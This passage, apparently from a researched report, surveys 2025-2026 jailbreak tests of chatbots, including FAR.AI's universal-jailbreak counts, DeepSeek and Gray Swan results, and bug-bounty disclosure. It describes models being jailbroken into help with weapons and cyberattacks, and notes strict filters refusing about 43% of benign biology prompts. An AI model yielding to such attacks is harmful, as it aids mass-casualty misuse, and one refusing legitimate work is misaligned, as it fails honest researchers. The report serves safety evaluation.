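To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 more, and if it worked on half of those too, they ran it on the domain's full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 in any one domain.

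| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But when the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains were ranked by success rate, the order was almost the same for the expert as for the random program. A developer could therefore use a low-effort random test to find out which domains need work, even if the test understates how easily an expert could exploit them.

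The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The $14,000 is a lower bound on what an attacker would probably have to spend, and there may be no universal jailbreak to find at any price. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks suggests that fewer than about one in 333 is universal, and the researchers used similar reasoning to estimate the bound.

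A model could hold in this test and still give harmful answers, because an attack that worked on half of the cyber requests wouldn't have counted. The automatic judges also missed 23.6% of the real successes when the researchers checked them against human labels on 600 responses. If they missed the same share everywhere, an attack that truly worked on 75% of requests would have scored about 58% and failed to qualify. The researchers found similar error rates for Gemini and an earlier Grok, so this probably doesn't explain the gap between the two pairs of models, but there may have been more universal jailbreaks than they counted.

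The biggest limitation is that Timm and colleagues excluded every attack that adapts to the target's replies, including BPJ and, by the same definition, PAIR and TAP. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but running so many of them on so many requests would have cost too much. "Held" therefore means that a model withstood 1,500 fixed attacks, most built from publicly known techniques.

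Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in AI Frontiers in August, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that held up in FAR.AI's test, to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, since *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the test as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

### A model that refused everything

Two months earlier, FAR.AI had tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent the model requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism through DeepSeek's official service. It refused every request in its plain form, but three simple attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain.

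The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest was the most successful, at 100%. Someone had posted it on social media for the previous version of the model, and it worked on the new one without changes. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas a model in Cunningham and colleagues' tests lost much of its accuracy when jailbroken.

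These results show that a perfect score on plain requests can mean little. They also don't depend on the attacker downloading the model, because the researchers attacked a service that DeepSeek controlled. DeepSeek could have added filters to that service to recognise a jailbreak already in circulation.

Cisco, the networking company, tested major chatbots with queries about biological weapons that July. Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that the researchers bypassed the safeguards within five turns of conversation. No model resisted fully. The highest attack success rate was 88%, which is a poor guide to how the best-defended chatbot did.

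### Five million messages

The most recent large test is Gray Swan's public competition, which ran from November 16 to 27, 2026. According to Gray Swan, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8 per 100 messages. The break rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke anything. Those who did averaged 133 breaks each, probably because someone who finds a working approach can reuse it. The 2.8% figure is therefore a misleading guide to what a typical participant could do.

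Gray Swan also benchmarks new models using attacks it collects from such competitions. The table shows the share of single attempts that succeeded against three models released in November.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's model did worse than OpenAI's two in both domains, but the gap was far smaller than the one FAR.AI found between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Google may have improved its safeguards since then. The gaps may also differ because the tests used different attacks and counted different things.

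### Why there is no single ranking

It is tempting to put all these results in one league table, but they measure different things.

| Test | Attacker | What it measured | Did a program learn from the replies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Expert staff | Hours to find a universal jailbreak | Not reported |
| UK AI Security Institute, February 2026 | BPJ | Queries and cost to find a universal jailbreak | Yes |
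| Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | Staff using simple attacks | Share of requests that got harmful answers | No |
| Timm and colleagues, July 2026 | A random program and one expert | Number and cost of universal jailbreaks | No |
| Gray Swan, November 2026 | The public | Breaks per message | Not reported |

Hours of expert work can't be converted into a percentage of messages that break a system. A system that breaks on 3% of messages might have no universal jailbreak, if the successes are scattered, or it might have one that only a few participants found. The attackers also differed. Specialists who jailbreak models for a living did the institute's seven hours of work, while anyone could enter the Gray Swan competition.

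Among these tests, only BPJ is known to have used a program that learned from the target's responses. FAR.AI's random search was automated, but it chose its 1,000 attacks without regard to earlier replies. Some people in Gray Swan's competition may have used programs, since the average participant sent about 1,260 messages over 12 days, but the results don't report those people separately. There is therefore much more public evidence on how current products withstand people and fixed attacks than on how they withstand searches like PAIR and TAP.

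Results also go out of date, sometimes without any change to the model's name, so a test result needs a date as well as a model version. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of a 542-prompt biology benchmark between October 6 and November 5, 2026. Most models' scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to about 57%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* treats such changes as evidence that companies keep adjusting the safeguards around their models.

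*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. A shared test would help. FAR.AI's leaderboard runs the same attacks on every model, so it is better for comparing companies than the other tests here. But a company that trained its filters on those attacks could resist them without being much safer against new ones.

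### After someone finds a way through

When a provider learns of a jailbreak, it can fix the weakness, act against the people using it, or both. Suppose a user discovers that a chatbot barred from giving out marmalade recipes will provide one if asked to write it as a sea shanty. Blocking that exact prompt is quick, but other users can get around the block by asking for a different shanty.

A better fix is to generate many variations, including sonnets and limericks, and retrain the classifier on them. The provider can also retrain the model itself to refuse, which usually takes longer. Either way, it needs to check that harmless requests, such as one for a shanty about whaling, still get through. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each discovered jailbreak into a reusable template for future tests, so that the weakness doesn't return in a later version of the model. DeepSeek's model,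 for example, was vulnerable to a jailbreak that had worked on its predecessor.

A provider dealing with a malicious user has good reason to both close the account and fix the weakness the user exploited. If it only closes the account, anyone else who knows the jailbreak can still use it. Fixing the weakness prevents this, but the person who found it can look for another. The provider can also search its records for other accounts that used the same technique.

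Fixes are least disruptive before release, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one made at that stage. SecureBio received early access on October 26 and tested versions of the model with different layers of protection switched off. When OpenAI disabled the biological classifiers, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and got updated configurations on November 6. The updated version refused every such request, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

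Versions with the full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so customers would probably never have noticed the gap. But if an attacker had got past the classifiers, the underlying model would have offered little resistance. Testing only the complete product would have missed this weakness. The evidence that the repair worked is more limited, because it comes from the same benchmark that exposed the problem.

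Other outside testers have worked with the companies in a similar way. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI found critical flaws in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and helped OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the risks. Davies describes finding and fixing attacks with the same two companies.

### Who can report a jailbreak?

People without such a relationship can sometimes report a jailbreak through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a researcher has to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the submission against criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's rules forbid participants to disclose even fixed jailbreaks without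 its express consent.

Some secrecy is sensible, because if a researcher posts a working jailbreak for weapons information before the company can respond, anyone can use it. But conventional software security usually handles this risk with an embargo of a few months, and a permanent ban goes much further than the danger requires. It is also unclear whether a researcher bound by one of these agreements may warn a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. Jailbreaks for one model sometimes work on another, so this uncertainty looks like the agreements' most harmful effect.

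Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. It doesn't pay for submissions, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company set up the programme after US export controls took Fable 5 offline, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure led to its greater openness.

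Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their security reporting programmes. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on reporting buttons in its products, which let users mark an answer as unsafe but not explain how the jailbreak works. SpaceXAI offers an email address for reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, but a company that ignores such a report seems unlikely to fix the problem.

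Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from acknowledging reports, because a written record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them. This is plausible, but companies could equally have failed to reply because nobody read the reports.

They propose that companies limit non-disclosure agreements, publish their grading criteria and accept reports all year. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, warn every affected company and coordinate publication. Conventional software has had such a clearinghouse, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process.

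### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's protections from training to public release. Much of it concerns containing models during research, because OpenAI published it after a July security incident involving its own agents. It also covers misuse by customers and the disclosure of incidents.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release. Outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse. OpenAI has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when they needed more time to meet its standards. Employees can flag safety incidents for possible publication, and disagreements go to the company's Safety Advisory Group.

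SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra supports the claim about outside testing. Its testers found a gap, OpenAI fixed it before release, and SecureBio then described it publicly. This also weakens the complaint that outside testers can never publish unflattering findings.

SecureBio was invited, though, and the critics are mainly concerned with people who aren't. A process that lets employees propose disclosures, with an internal group settling disputes, doesn't help an independent researcher whose submission OpenAI has rejected or kept secret. OpenAI's account therefore leaves most of the criticism unanswered. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for the companies, so he is not a neutral critic, but his complaints about bounty rules concern written terms that others can check.

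### Why some harms are better defended

Companies defend against some kinds of misuse more than others. A classifier trained to detect requests about biological weapons won't detect fraud, so each new category needs additional rules, data and testing. Developers have focused most on the harms that could kill the most people. The UK AI Security Institute also found gaps within categories, where a model answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

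Grok's defences improved unevenly between versions 4.3 and 4.5. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3. The same set of attacks produced none for biology against Grok 4.5, but it produced a similar or greater number than before in each of the other four domains.

Some harmful requests are also easier to distinguish from legitimate work than others. Very few people have an innocent reason to ask how to spread a nerve agent. But a security engineer checking their own company's network may ask for exactly what an attacker would want, so a strict cyber filter will obstruct many honest users.

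SecureBio points out that methods for making vaccines can also contribute to misuse. Its benchmark therefore divides biology requests into three tiers: a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, which it thinks companies should restrict; risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss; and ordinary biology, which should be open to everyone. A company that uses one strict filter for all three will look secure but refuse legitimate requests from biologists. Even after its score improved, the Anthropic model that SecureBio tracked left about 43% of the benign prompts unanswered.

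Biology is also not always the best-defended subject. In Gray Swan's November results, all three models were jailbroken slightly more often on biological weapons than on chemical ones, although the two benchmarks may differ in difficulty.

### Open-weight models

Protection is weakest for open-weight models because their users can remove it. According to Davies' talk, they are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. The comparison depends heavily on which closed system it uses, since the UK AI Security Institute found that some poorly defended closed models took about as little time to break as open-weight ones. Still, a provider can patch a closed model, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

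This also limits what safeguards on closed models can achieve. In late 2025 the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model can help with something dangerous, an open one may be able to do the same within a year, without a filter. Strong safeguards on the leading models can still delay easy access to a dangerous ability. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments and others can use it to prepare, for example by strengthening oversight and using the same abilities for defence.
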